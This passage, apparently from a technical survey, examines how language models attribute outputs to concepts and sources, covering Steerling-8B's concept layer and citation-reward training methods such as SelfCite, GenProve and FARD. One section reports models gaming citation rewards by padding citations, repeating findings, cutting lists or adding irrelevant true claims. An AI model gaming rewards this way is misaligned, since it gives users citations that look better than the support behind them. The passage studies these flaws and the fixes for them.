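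Suppose the model is about to write "kilometres" in a sentence about the Moon's size. With invented numbers, the score might break down like this:

| Part | Activation | Score at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: lunar astronomy | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Known concept: units of length | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| All unknown concepts | | | 2.1 |
| Residual | | | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 8.0 |

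Setting "units of length" to zero while holding everything else fixed lowers the score by exactly 2.4. The breakdown accounts for the whole score, but more than a third of it has no human-readable label.

Madsen and colleagues calculate the share of the score that comes from concepts by adding the absolute sizes of the known and unknown parts and dividing by the total for all three parts, including the residual. In this example, the share is $(5.1 + 2.1) / 8.0$, or 90%. Steerling-8B averages 87.6%. That average includes the unknown concepts, so it overstates how much of a prediction a reader could understand.

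The concept share can also be high when the residual has a large effect on the score. If known concepts contributed +10, unknown concepts −9 and the residual +2, the concept share would be about 90%, but removing the residual would cut the score from 3 to 1.

A better check is to remove the residual and measure how well the model performs. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The developers had randomly switched the residual off during training, which trained the model to work without it. But when they trained a smaller model with no residual at all, its capabilities suffered enough that they decided to keep the residual.

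### Looking up similar training text

Steerling-8B finds training documents through a separate search over the 11 billion labelled passages, since the concept layer does not lead back to any document. The model that labelled the passages also turned each one into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and Guide Labs stored compressed versions of these vectors in an index of about 808 gigabytes.

When a user selects part of an answer, a program runs that part through Steerling-8B and averages the vectors the model produces. A small trained network converts the average into the format of the index, and a search returns the passages with the most similar vectors.

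Madsen and colleagues say that their search measures similarity and that they "do not claim training influence". They offer it as a rough substitute because estimating influence would take too much computation at this scale. In their one reported test of its accuracy, they used 1,000 passages from the index as queries, and the right passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This tests how well the compressed index works, but not whether the search results are related to an answer.

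The search does not fully meet the paper's own standard, even as a measure of similarity. Madsen and colleagues argue that such a search is meaningful if it reflects how the model itself represents text, which is guaranteed when the same network makes the predictions and the index. A different model made Steerling-8B's index, and a learned conversion connects the two models. The conversion may work well, but it does not guarantee that the search reflects how Steerling-8B represents text.

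The company's announcements make a stronger claim. The release announcement says users can trace an answer to the training data that "drove the output". It also describes a display of how the answer's concepts are distributed across collections such as Wikipedia, and presents this as showing where the model's knowledge originated. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a post from the following month, refers to the training documents that "shaped" an output. Both posts describe sources that contributed to the output, but the method in the paper finds passages on similar subjects. A user who relied on the announcements could easily mistake these passages for contributing sources.

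A passage can also resemble a model's output without supporting it. A search for "The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across" might return a page that gives the wrong diameter, because both are about the Moon's size. A reader would still have to open the passage and compare the figures.

### The cost of labelled concepts

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. With the same number of concepts, it would make up less than 1% of a much larger model, because the rest of the network grows faster. Labelling the training corpus takes additional work that these percentages don't measure.

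The loss in capability is less clear from benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues compared the model, before instruction tuning, with six open models of similar size.

| Model | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The other six models average 57.8, which puts Steerling-8B about 11% behind in relative terms. They used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, which could explain much of the gap. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks and five similar models averaging 45.4. All of these models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones of the same size would score higher.

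The comparison cannot isolate the effect of concepts on performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. LLaDA is the only other diffusion model among them. The right comparison would be with an eight-billion-parameter version of Steerling trained on the same text without concepts.

Madsen and colleagues did make that kind of comparison with smaller models. They trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. In all four groups, the loss fell as a power of computation. The exponent was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them for next-token models, and −0.053 without and −0.072 with them for diffusion models. They conclude that concepts impose a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases.

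Madsen and colleagues caution that the steeper exponents probably reflect a handicap in the smallest models, not a sign that models with concepts would eventually overtake the others. At ten million weights, the concept layer makes up about 89% of the model, which leaves little room for anything else. As models grow, that handicap shrinks and the loss falls unusually fast.

A formula fitted to the small models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which is worse than predicted but fairly close for such a long extrapolation.

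Madsen and colleagues also found that measures of interpretability improved as the small models grew. Predictions for Steerling-8B were again close for three of the four measures. The exception was the overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better. The actual value was 1.55, better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based only on computation. But another formula, which accounted for model size and training text separately and fitted the small diffusion models better, predicted 0.62, much less overlap than Steerling-8B showed. The evidence that interpretability improves with scale is therefore weaker for this measure.

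### Whether the labels describe the computation

After the release, simulus objected in *simulus shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that training concepts to match labels might only make the model appear interpretable, and that the attributed concepts might have no causal effect on its decisions. This objection reflects a general worry about training a model to look good on the same measure that people use to inspect it.

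A concept's contribution is part of the output score, so changing it while holding the other parts fixed changes the score by a known amount. The objection, taken literally, is therefore wrong about the output. But this doesn't show that the concept's label is accurate, or that the computation in earlier layers involved reasoning about anything the label describes.

Madsen and colleagues separate these issues with five conditions for what they call inherent interpretability.

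| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept is part of the computation that produces the output. |
| Agreement | Its contribution predicts, within a set tolerance, what happens when somebody changes it. |
| Validity | The change puts the model in a state that training prepared it for. |
| Interpretation | The label accurately describes what the concept's activation represents. |
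| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest. |

The first three make an explanation causally faithful, and the other two make it semantically faithful. The concept layer's arithmetic ensures nativeness and agreement for changes made within the layer. Validity took more work, because when the researchers added a concept's vector to the pretrained model's earlier layers to steer it towards a subject, about a third of the concepts never activated at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such changes during pretraining.

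They then gave the model short periods of training with concept vectors added. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for how strongly the target concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the rating for quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. The combined score rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Steering therefore has an effect, but no clear advantage over putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, which had already scored 1.16 with the pretrained model.

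Interpretation is the hardest condition to meet. Madsen and colleagues tested the concept library by showing people words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. People found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, they rated the fit of the library's labels at an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for labels other people had written. The labels evidently suit the passages, but the study did not examine what Steerling-8B's activations represent.

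Those activations can carry information that their labels don't describe, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. If its activation is 0.9 in passages about men's sport and 0.7 in passages about women's, the model can use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". The breakdown would correctly show how much "sports" contributed to each pronoun, but not that the contribution depended on gender information.

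The training loss for concepts may do little to prevent this. Labels apply to whole passages, so the loss combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the passage's masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

With ten such tokens, an activation of either 0.7 or 0.9 at each token gives a probability above 0.9999. The loss is almost zero in both cases, so training does little to prevent the difference between them from encoding something else.

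Madsen and colleagues' main defence is to replace the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels for part of training. While the labels are in place, the model cannot improve its predictions by encoding extra information in the activations. They used labels all the time at first and about half the time by the end of pretraining. During the next stage they reduced this to zero to match ordinary use, where no labels are available, which left the rest of training without this protection.

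Their measurements might not reveal the problem. One checks whether the model detects the right concepts in a passage, and in another, a language model judges whether each concept favours words that fit its label. The "sports" concept could do well on both. A more direct test would check whether the concept's activation still predicts the athletes' gender among passages that are equally about sport.

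## Training models to cite documents they are given

A model with the evidence in its input may still cite a passage that doesn't support its claim, or overlook one that does. Developers can reduce these errors by rewarding good citations during training, but it is hard to define a reward that a model can earn only by citing well.

### GopherCite's verbatim quotes

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early model trained this way. GopherCite is a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights that backs its answers with quotes. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and puts text from the results into the model's input. The model then writes an answer, the title of a page and a passage from that page. A program allows only passages that appear word for word in the source, much as source-aware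 training allows only real identifiers.

Human raters compared pairs of responses, judging whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote was enough to support the whole answer. Menick and colleagues trained a second model to predict the raters' preferences, then used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The finished model gave plausible, supported answers to 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of open-ended questions from ELI5. When the system declined to answer the third of the questions where its confidence was lowest, those figures rose to 90% and 80% of the questions it answered.

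A reader can check a short quote quickly, but GopherCite sometimes picked misleading quotes, even from authoritative sources. The method also doesn't ensure that the quote is the reason for the answer, because the model writes the answer first and then picks a quote to support it.

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used automatic checks instead. They gave separate rewards for the correctness of the answer, the support for each sentence and the relevance of each citation, so that training could target the sentence or citation at fault.

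### SelfCite's deletion test

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, calculate a reward from the model's own probabilities, without raters or a separate judge. Every sentence in the input has a number, and the model cites sentences by number after each statement it writes. Let $C$ be all the sentences in the input, $E$ the cited ones and $r$ the statement. One part of the reward measures how much less probable the statement becomes when a program deletes the cited sentences:

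$$\text{drop} = \log P(r \mid C) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

The other part measures how well the probability holds up when the program keeps only the cited sentences:

$$\text{hold} = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C).$$

The first term of the drop cancels the last term of the hold, so the total is

$$\text{reward} = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

Suppose a page about the Moon has several sentences, including one that gives its diameter and one that gives the length of its orbit. The model has written "The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across", which has a probability of 0.50 given the whole page. Three possible citations would score as follows, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

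| Cited text | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter sentence | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.30 | −0.22 | 2.08 |
| Orbit sentence | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −2.53 | −2.53 |
| The whole page | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3.22 | 0.00 | 3.22 |

The diameter sentence scores much higher than the orbit sentence, but citing the whole page scores highest because the formula doesn't penalize length. Chuang and colleagues therefore reject any citation longer than 384 tokens unless it is a single sentence.

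The reward also works less well for facts the model can already state without the source, because deleting even a good source would barely lower the statement's probability.

The simplest way to use the reward needs no training. After each statement, a program samples ten possible citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. A better citation can score only slightly higher. In one example, the model's original citation included an irrelevant sentence and missed a necessary one, and scored 0.547. The best alternative corrected both errors and scored 0.578.

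Sampling ten citations for every statement is slow, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to produce the better ones directly. For each of about 2,000 questions, they paired two answers that contained the same statements, the first with the original citations and the second with the highest-scoring ones. They then trained the model to make the second answer more probable relative to the first.

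The starting model was LongCite-8B, which other researchers had already trained on 45,000 answers with citations. The test was LongBench-Cite, a set of five long-document tasks on which GPT-4o judges the citations. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only when both are high.

| System | Citation F1 | Average tokens per citation |
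|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to cite | 65.6 | 220 |
| ContextCite | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93 |
| LongCite-8B after SelfCite training | 77.9 | 106 |
| SelfCite training and best of ten | 79.1 | 95 |

ContextCite, an earlier method, estimates each sentence's influence from many random deletions, 256 in this case. SelfCite makes fewer deletions because it only chooses among citations the model has already suggested.

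SelfCite training raised the correctness score of LongCite-8B's answers only from 69.6 to 69.8. Chuang and colleagues also tried replacing LongCite's training examples with answers from an ordinary Llama model, labeled using ContextCite. The model trained on these examples reached an F1 of 71.5, but its answer score fell from 71.7 to 64.7, perhaps because the training data lacked general instruction-following examples.

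A high reward is evidence that the cited sentences are contributing sources, because the statement's probability depends on them. On the benchmark, however, GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sentences were supporting sources. The results therefore show that choosing citations by their influence also improves support, but they don't independently test whether the trained model cites the sentences that influenced it.

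### GenProve's labelled links

A reader needs to check a conclusion drawn from a source more carefully than a sentence copied from it. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to distinguish the two. After each sentence of its answer, the model lists the source sentences that support it and labels how each one relates to the answer sentence, using one of three relations. The examples below are invented.

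| Relation | What the source contains | What the answer states |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across." | The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across. |
| Compression | Several sentences on the Moon's dark plains and bright highlands | The Moon's surface has dark plains and bright highlands. |
| Inference | The diameters of the Moon and the Earth | The Moon is just over a quarter as wide as the Earth. |

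Wei and colleagues built a dataset called ReFInE to train and test the model, using existing questions with source documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed the links and labels. Three annotators removed unusable examples, and three experts then checked that the cited sentences supported each statement and that the labels were correct. The dataset has 12,540 examples for supervised training, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. Quotation is the most common relation in all three parts.

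Supervised training teaches Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, to imitate the labelled answers. The next stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The score is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{sim}} + \beta R_{\text{prov}},$$

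where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. $R_{\text{sim}}$ measures how closely each sentence the model writes matches the wording of the nearest sentence in the reference answer. $R_{\text{prov}}$ works in the other direction. For each sentence in the reference answer, a program finds the closest sentence in the model's answer and calculates the F1 score of its links.

Suppose the reference links a statement to sentence 6 of document 1 as a quotation and to sentence 3 of document 2 as an inference. The model cites both sentences but labels both links as quotations. The second link gets no credit because its relation is wrong, even though its source is correct. One of the two links matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

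GenProve's links had an F1 score of 51.2 on the test set, compared with 44.6 for GLM-4.5, which is more than 40 times as large, and 42.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-8B scored 32.5 before training. The comparison favours GenProve because it had learned ReFInE's labelling conventions from thousands of examples, while the other models had only a prompt. A model could also lose marks for citing a different sentence from the labelled one, even if it supported the statement equally well. These conventions may partly explain why GPT-5 scored only 17.9.

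GenProve did much better when it was scored only on whether it cited the right documents, with 94% precision and 93% recall. Most of its errors were therefore in choosing the sentence or the relation.

Wei and colleagues also trained versions that left out parts of the method. In the table below, BLEU measures how much of an answer's wording matches the reference, and the rating comes from another language model on a five-point scale.

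| Version | F1 of links | BLEU | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
| Supervised training only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
| Reward for links only | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| Reward for wording only | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |

Reinforcement learning improved the overall rating but added less than one point to the F1 score, so nearly all of the improvement in the links came from the supervised examples. Rewarding only the links improved them further but made the answers worse.

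Surprisingly, rewarding wording alone made the wording worse, possibly because $R_{\text{sim}}$ is an average over the sentences the model writes. A model could raise it by writing only the one or two sentences it was most confident about. $R_{\text{prov}}$ discourages this because every sentence missing from the answer counts as zero.

Compression and inference remain much harder than quotation, even though GenProve improved most on those two. In one error Wei and colleagues describe, the model cited relevant evidence but mislabeled the relation. Such errors matter to readers who use the labels to decide what to check.

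Requiring models to cite single sentences may make the task harder. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) tested models of four sizes and found that they cited worst at the finest level of detail and best at intermediate levels. When a model cites a larger block of text, the citation can still be correct if the location is slightly off, but the reader has more to search through.

### Rewards for models that search

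Search agents are models that find their own evidence by querying a search engine and opening pages, often over dozens of steps, and then write an answer with citations. Developers usually train them on questions with one short correct answer and reward only that answer, so an agent earns the full reward for a correct answer even if it guessed or skipped half of the checks.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, add a reward for citing evidence for every part of the question. Take the question "Where did the commander of the crewed mission that landed in the Sea of Tranquillity take his first degree?" Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements with blanks for the unknown names. With the blanks filled in, this question gives three:

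1. Apollo 11 landed in the Sea of Tranquillity.
2. Neil Armstrong commanded Apollo 11.
3. Neil Armstrong took his first degree at Purdue University.

A statement counts if the agent's response names everyone and everything in it, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the answer. Suppose an agent answers "Purdue" and cites pages that support statements 1 and 3 but not 2. Only statement 3 counts, because the cited pages don't connect the landing to Armstrong, so the agent's citation score $s$ is 1/3.

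The total reward is

$$R = (1 - \alpha)\, o + \alpha\, o\, \frac{s}{s_{\max}},$$

where $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $s_{\max}$ is the best citation score in the group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If another agent's attempt in the group supported all three statements, the attempt above would earn $0.7 + 0.3 \times 1/3 = 0.8$, and the better one would earn 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent cites its sources.

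Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with plain GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and a long context, the citation reward raised accuracy by an average of 6.0 percentage points across four benchmarks. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 24.8%.

The citations improved as well. On questions that all versions answered correctly, the agent trained with the citation reward gave a complete chain of support for an average of 5.2 out of 10.1 statements, or about half. Without the citation reward, the average was 4.0, down from 4.5 before reinforcement learning, so rewarding only the answer made the agent's evidence worse.

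The gain in accuracy did not appear in a later comparison by another group. In *STAMP*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on different questions. Across three benchmarks, the model averaged 23.6% with the citation reward and 24.1% with plain GRPO. The training settings also differed, so this doesn't show that the original result was wrong, but it does suggest that the benefit depends on such details.

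STAMP uses citations to identify which searches were useful. Plain GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage $A$, which is how far the attempt's reward is above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Yet 83.5% of the steps in successful attempts turned up none of the evidence needed. STAMP traces each supporting page that the agent cites back to the step that first found it, and changes that step's advantage to

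$$A' = A\,(1 + \text{sign}(A)\, c).$$

The credit $c$ increases with how much of the answer the page supports, up to 0.10. With a credit of 0.06, a step's advantage of 1 becomes 1.06, and −1 becomes −0.94. Training therefore reinforces a useful search slightly more after a success and penalises it slightly less after a failure.

Adding STAMP raised the three-benchmark average from 24.1% to 26.7% with plain GRPO, and from 23.6% to 26.0% with the citation reward. This is the stronger evidence that citations help train search agents, because Xu and colleagues kept the base model, data and search tools the same. These agents still score far below the best systems in the same paper, with the best STAMP version reaching 20.9% on BrowseComp and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro reaching 77.3%.

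The method depends on an accurate judge of whether a page supports a statement. When Xu and colleagues replaced the judge model with a program that looked for matching names and keywords, accuracy on BrowseComp fell to 15.6%, below the 18.9% for plain GRPO, which uses no citation signal.

### Earning the reward without better citations

A reward that counts citations without checking them favours models that cite more. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes a scoring model trained only on surface features of citations. It scored the output of models that had been through later tuning higher 86% of the time, because that output contained more citations. The study concludes that such rewards are a possible but unproven cause of invented references. Proving it would require changing the reward during training, which the study did not do.

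Even when each citation is checked, a model can learn to cite too much, because a long list is more likely to contain the right source. In SelfCite's training, the highest-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so a model could learn to prefer longer citations. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations, so that length no longer distinguished good from bad. Without this step, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens, precision on one task fell from 82.3% to 62.9%, and the F1 score was lower than before any SelfCite training.

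Other designs directly limit how much a model cites. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 web addresses per answer. *RecaLLM* (2026), which trains a model to quote relevant passages from its input as it reasons, allows quotations up to a certain density, then repeatedly halves the reward as the density rises further. *Thomson* (2026) reduces the reward for repeatedly citing the same easily found source.

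Shin and Kim (2026) give the most detailed account of these problems in *GLoC-EHR*, where they trained a small model to list findings from a patient's health record before predicting an outcome such as death in hospital. An early version of the reward gave credit for every finding that appeared in the record. Responses with at least ten duplicate findings earned an average of 0.63, while those with fewer than three duplicates earned 0.15, because repeating a true finding lowered the proportion of false ones.

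Another version divided the credit by the length of the list, and the average list shrank from 11.0 to 5.6 findings. Precision roughly doubled, partly because the model left findings out, but later in training the number of distinct, correct findings fell from 3.1 to 2.6.

The final version scores a list of $m$ findings as

$$S = \frac{1}{\max(m, 4)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \xi_i.$$

The credit $\xi_i$ is zero for a false or repeated finding. For a correct one it is $1 - f$, where $f$ is the share of training records that contain the finding. A routine blood test that appears in 90% of records gets 0.1, while a heart condition that appears in 20% gets 0.8. If a model lists both, repeats the heart condition and adds a false finding, it scores $0.9 / 4 = 0.225$. Listing only the heart condition would score $0.8 / 4 = 0.2$, so cutting the list no longer raises the score. Under the version that divided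 by the list's length, the same cut would have raised the score from 0.225 to 0.8.

This reward still has flaws. With more than four findings, dropping a weak one raises the score, so Shin and Kim report the number of distinct correct findings as well as precision. The program that checks findings against the record also accepts vague ones. For example, a model can earn full credit by writing only "sodium" when the record shows low sodium.

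Models can also make claims that are true and easy to support but don't answer the question. The best measurements of this problem come from rewards for factual accuracy, which have the same weakness. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of claims that were correct raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, partly because some of its facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the preference rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

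A relevance reward has little effect if its weight is too small. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that, under one method with a relevance reward, the total reward still rose as a model added true but irrelevant claims. About two-fifths of long answers contained such claims, regardless of training method.

A search agent can similarly find a person or place that fits one statement in the question but has nothing to do with the answer. The requirement for a connected chain is meant to prevent this. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from a smaller agent's training, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. When they kept the requirement but rewarded citations in wrong answers as well as right ones, accuracy fell to 13.3%, lower than before reinforcement learning.

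Most of these rewards check only whether the cited text supports the claim, so an agent can earn the full reward by answering from memory and citing a page that agrees. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) addresses this by altering the retrieved evidence during training and basing part of the reward on how the agent's output changes.

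## Training a student model on a teacher's cited reasoning

A model solving an arithmetic problem can cite the question and its own earlier steps when it has no documents to cite. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Multi-step Reasoning through Fine-Grained Causal-aware Attribution Reasoning Distillation*, trained small models to do this with FARD, a form of distillation in which the teacher writes cited rationales instead of plain chains of thought. A penalty discourages the student from attending to text that a step doesn't cite.

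### A cited rationale and its graph

Chu and colleagues illustrate the format with a problem about Ginger, who weaves mats from straws. One mat uses 20 red straws, 30 orange straws, and half as many green straws as orange ones. The question is how many straws 10 mats require. The solution lists facts from the question as numbered premises, breaks the problem into sub-questions, and answers each one in a step that ends with its citations.

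| Label | Content | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | Red straws per mat: 20 | |
| f2 | Orange straws per mat: 30 | |
| f3 | Green straws per mat: half the number of orange | |
| q1 | Find the number of green straws per mat. | |
| r1 | 1/2 × 30 = 15 | f2, f3 |
| q2 | Find the total number of straws per mat. | |
| r2 | 20 + 30 + 15 = 65 | f1, f2, r1 |
| q3 | Find the number of straws for 10 mats. | |
| r3 | 10 × 65 = 650 | r2 |

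A program turns the citations into a dependency graph, with an arrow to each step from everything it cites and from its sub-question. Without the sub-questions, the graph is

$$\{f_2, f_3\} \to r_1, \qquad \{f_1, f_2, r_1\} \to r_2, \qquad \{r_2\} \to r_3.$$

A reader who doubts the 650 can follow the arrows back to 65, and from there to the 20, 30 and 15 straws. The 10, which is the number of mats, is harder to trace because it is not among the numbered premises and r3 cites only r2. The reader has to notice that it is missing and find it in the question.

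When a question needs outside knowledge, a chain of citations can end at a claim with no source. One of Chu and colleagues' examples asks whether a block of iron would sink in water. The solution lists the densities of iron and water as numbered facts, although the question gives neither. A model that follows this example has to recall such figures from its parameters, and then cites them the same way it cites premises from the question.

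### Producing the training examples

The training problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 maths word problems for schoolchildren. The teacher is LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Given four worked examples of the cited format, it writes 32 solutions to each problem. To vary the solutions, Chu and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 1.3, which makes less likely words appear more often.

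A program then discards every solution with a wrong final answer and checks the form of the rest. Each solution must have a list of facts, a reasoning section and an answer. Each step needs its own number, a sub-question and citations that refer to existing premises or steps. The citations must not form loops, since a step cannot rest on a conclusion that depends on it.

Many of the remaining solutions are nearly identical. To keep a varied set, the program measures how much the short word sequences in each pair overlap, using the Jaccard index, which Khalifa and colleagues used for lists of identifiers. It removes one solution from the most similar pair and repeats until ten are left. The teacher writes more than 200,000 solutions to about 7,000 training problems, and 68,000 of those solutions become training examples.

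The students are two LLaMA2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They train on the examples twice, learning to predict the words of each solution from the problem.

### The attention penalty

Next-word training teaches the student to write "f2, f3" after r1, but does not require it to use those premises when it generates r1. These premises are supporting sources for the step, and the penalty is meant to make them contributing sources too.

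It does this by changing the student's attention. Each token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it, in shares that add up to 1. Let $a_{p,q}$ be the share that token $p$ gives to token $q$. The attention that one segment of text, $i$, gives to another, $j$, is

$$a^{(g)}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{|i|} \sum_{p \in i} \sum_{q \in j} a_{p,q},$$

where $|i|$ is the number of tokens in segment $i$. If r1 had only two tokens, and they gave 10% and 14% of their attention to f1, the result would be 0.12.

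A reasoning step may attend freely to the original question, its own sub-question, whatever it cites and itself. Attention to any other segment counts towards the penalty. If $R$ is the set of reasoning steps and $U(i)$ is the set of segments that step $i$ should not attend to, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{i \in R} \; \sum_{j \in U(i)} a^{(g)}_{i,j}.$$

The condition printed with Chu and colleagues' formula has $i$ and $j$ reversed, which contradicts their explanation that r1 should not attend to f1.

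Suppose r1 divides its attention as follows, with invented numbers.

| Segment | Share of r1's attention | Counts towards the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.30 | No |
| Sub-question q1 | 0.15 | No |
| f1 (red straws) | 0.12 | Yes |
| f2 (orange straws) | 0.20 | No |
| f3 (green straws) | 0.15 | No |
| r1 itself | 0.08 | No |

The penalty for this step is 0.12. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

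where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next word and $\beta$ is 0.01. If the prediction loss were 0.5 and no other step added to the penalty, the total would be $0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.12 = 0.5012$. The student can lower it slightly by moving attention from f1 to the permitted segments. In the full solution, r2's attention to f3 would also count, as would r3's attention to any of the three premises or to r1.

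### Whether attention follows logic

In using this penalty, Chu and colleagues assume that a step should attend mainly to what it logically depends on. They base this on work by Hou, Li and colleagues (2023). *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* tested whether a simple classifier could identify, from a model's attention, which parts of the input a problem required. The classifier usually succeeded for a GPT-2 model trained on tasks such as finding the third smallest of 16 numbers. Disabling the parts of the attention mechanism that responded to the size of the numbers also sharply reduced accuracy, which showed that the model depended on those parts.

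The evidence was weaker for LLaMA-7B, which had to judge whether a claim followed from a list of statements. Hou and colleagues scored the classifier on a scale where 0 meant it did no better than with a randomly initialised network and 100 was perfect. Its score for finding the useful statements was 45 when the list had four statements and 9 when it had 24. LLaMA still judged 86% of the claims correctly with 24 statements, so it must have been using information that the classifier could barely detect. A second score, for working out the order of the reasoning once the useful statements were known, was much higher, at about 80.

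Both models answered without writing out any reasoning, and Hou and colleagues leave chain-of-thought to future work. FARD therefore applies their finding to a different kind of task. It also assumes that forcing attention into this pattern will improve the reasoning.

The penalty also has loopholes. The original question mentions the 20 red straws, so r1 can get that information there without penalty. Information from f1 can also reach r1 indirectly when r1 attends to f2 and f3. The model processes these after f1, so their internal representations may already contain information about the red straws. The formula also treats attention as a single set of shares, whereas LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 sets, one for each of the 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers. In some heads, attention to uncited text may be useful, such as for keeping names and grammar consistent.

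Chu and colleagues found that the penalty tended to be lower in correct solutions and that students trained without it did somewhat worse. Neither result shows that the students rely on the premises they cite.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) tested reliance more directly. It compared a model's predictions when the model could use everything it had written with its predictions when it could use only the steps that logically supported the next one. In a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, 18% to 26% of the dependence on earlier steps, depending on the problem set, was on steps that did not logically support the next one. This share was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct, which is a reason to doubt that training a model to rely more on the logically supporting steps will make its answers more accurate.

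Liu, Zhang and Lei trained a smaller Qwen model partly to predict each step from its supporting steps alone, a goal close to FARD's, but this did not reduce the share outside the logical support. On a set of competition maths problems, the share was 17.3% before training and 19.7% after it, compared with 19.8% after ordinary training on correct solutions.

Another approach is to copy the teacher's attention instead of inferring what it should be from citations. *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention* (2026) trains the student to match the teacher's measured attention to key words at each step. This requires access to the teacher's internal workings, while FARD needs only the text the teacher generates.

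Changing what a model attends to may not change the evidence it quotes. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) describes students that learned to attend more to the evidence in clinical notes when assigning medical codes. When they gave a correct code, their reasoning quoted the evidence for it 49–58% of the time, compared with 48–51% for students trained on ordinary chains of thought and 51% for a student with no such training.

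### Correct answers with wrong citations

FARD's filters check the final answer and the form of the citations, but not whether each step follows from what it cites. Suppose the teacher had cited f1 and f3 for r1, instead of f2 and f3. The answer would still be 650, the citations would refer to real premises, and the graph would have no loops, so the solution would pass. The student would then be penalized for attending to f2, which gives the 30 orange straws needed for r1, but not for attending to the red straws.

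Chu and colleagues show the teacher four worked examples, one of which contains this kind of mistake. In premises 1 to 5, Grandma puts three mushrooms on a salad, twice as many cherry tomatoes as mushrooms, four times as many pickles as tomatoes, and four times as many bacon bits as pickles, and a third of the bacon bits are red. The solution continues as follows.

| Step | Calculation | Cites | Should cite |
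|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 tomatoes | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 7 | 4 × 6 = 24 pickles | 2, 3 | 3, 6 |
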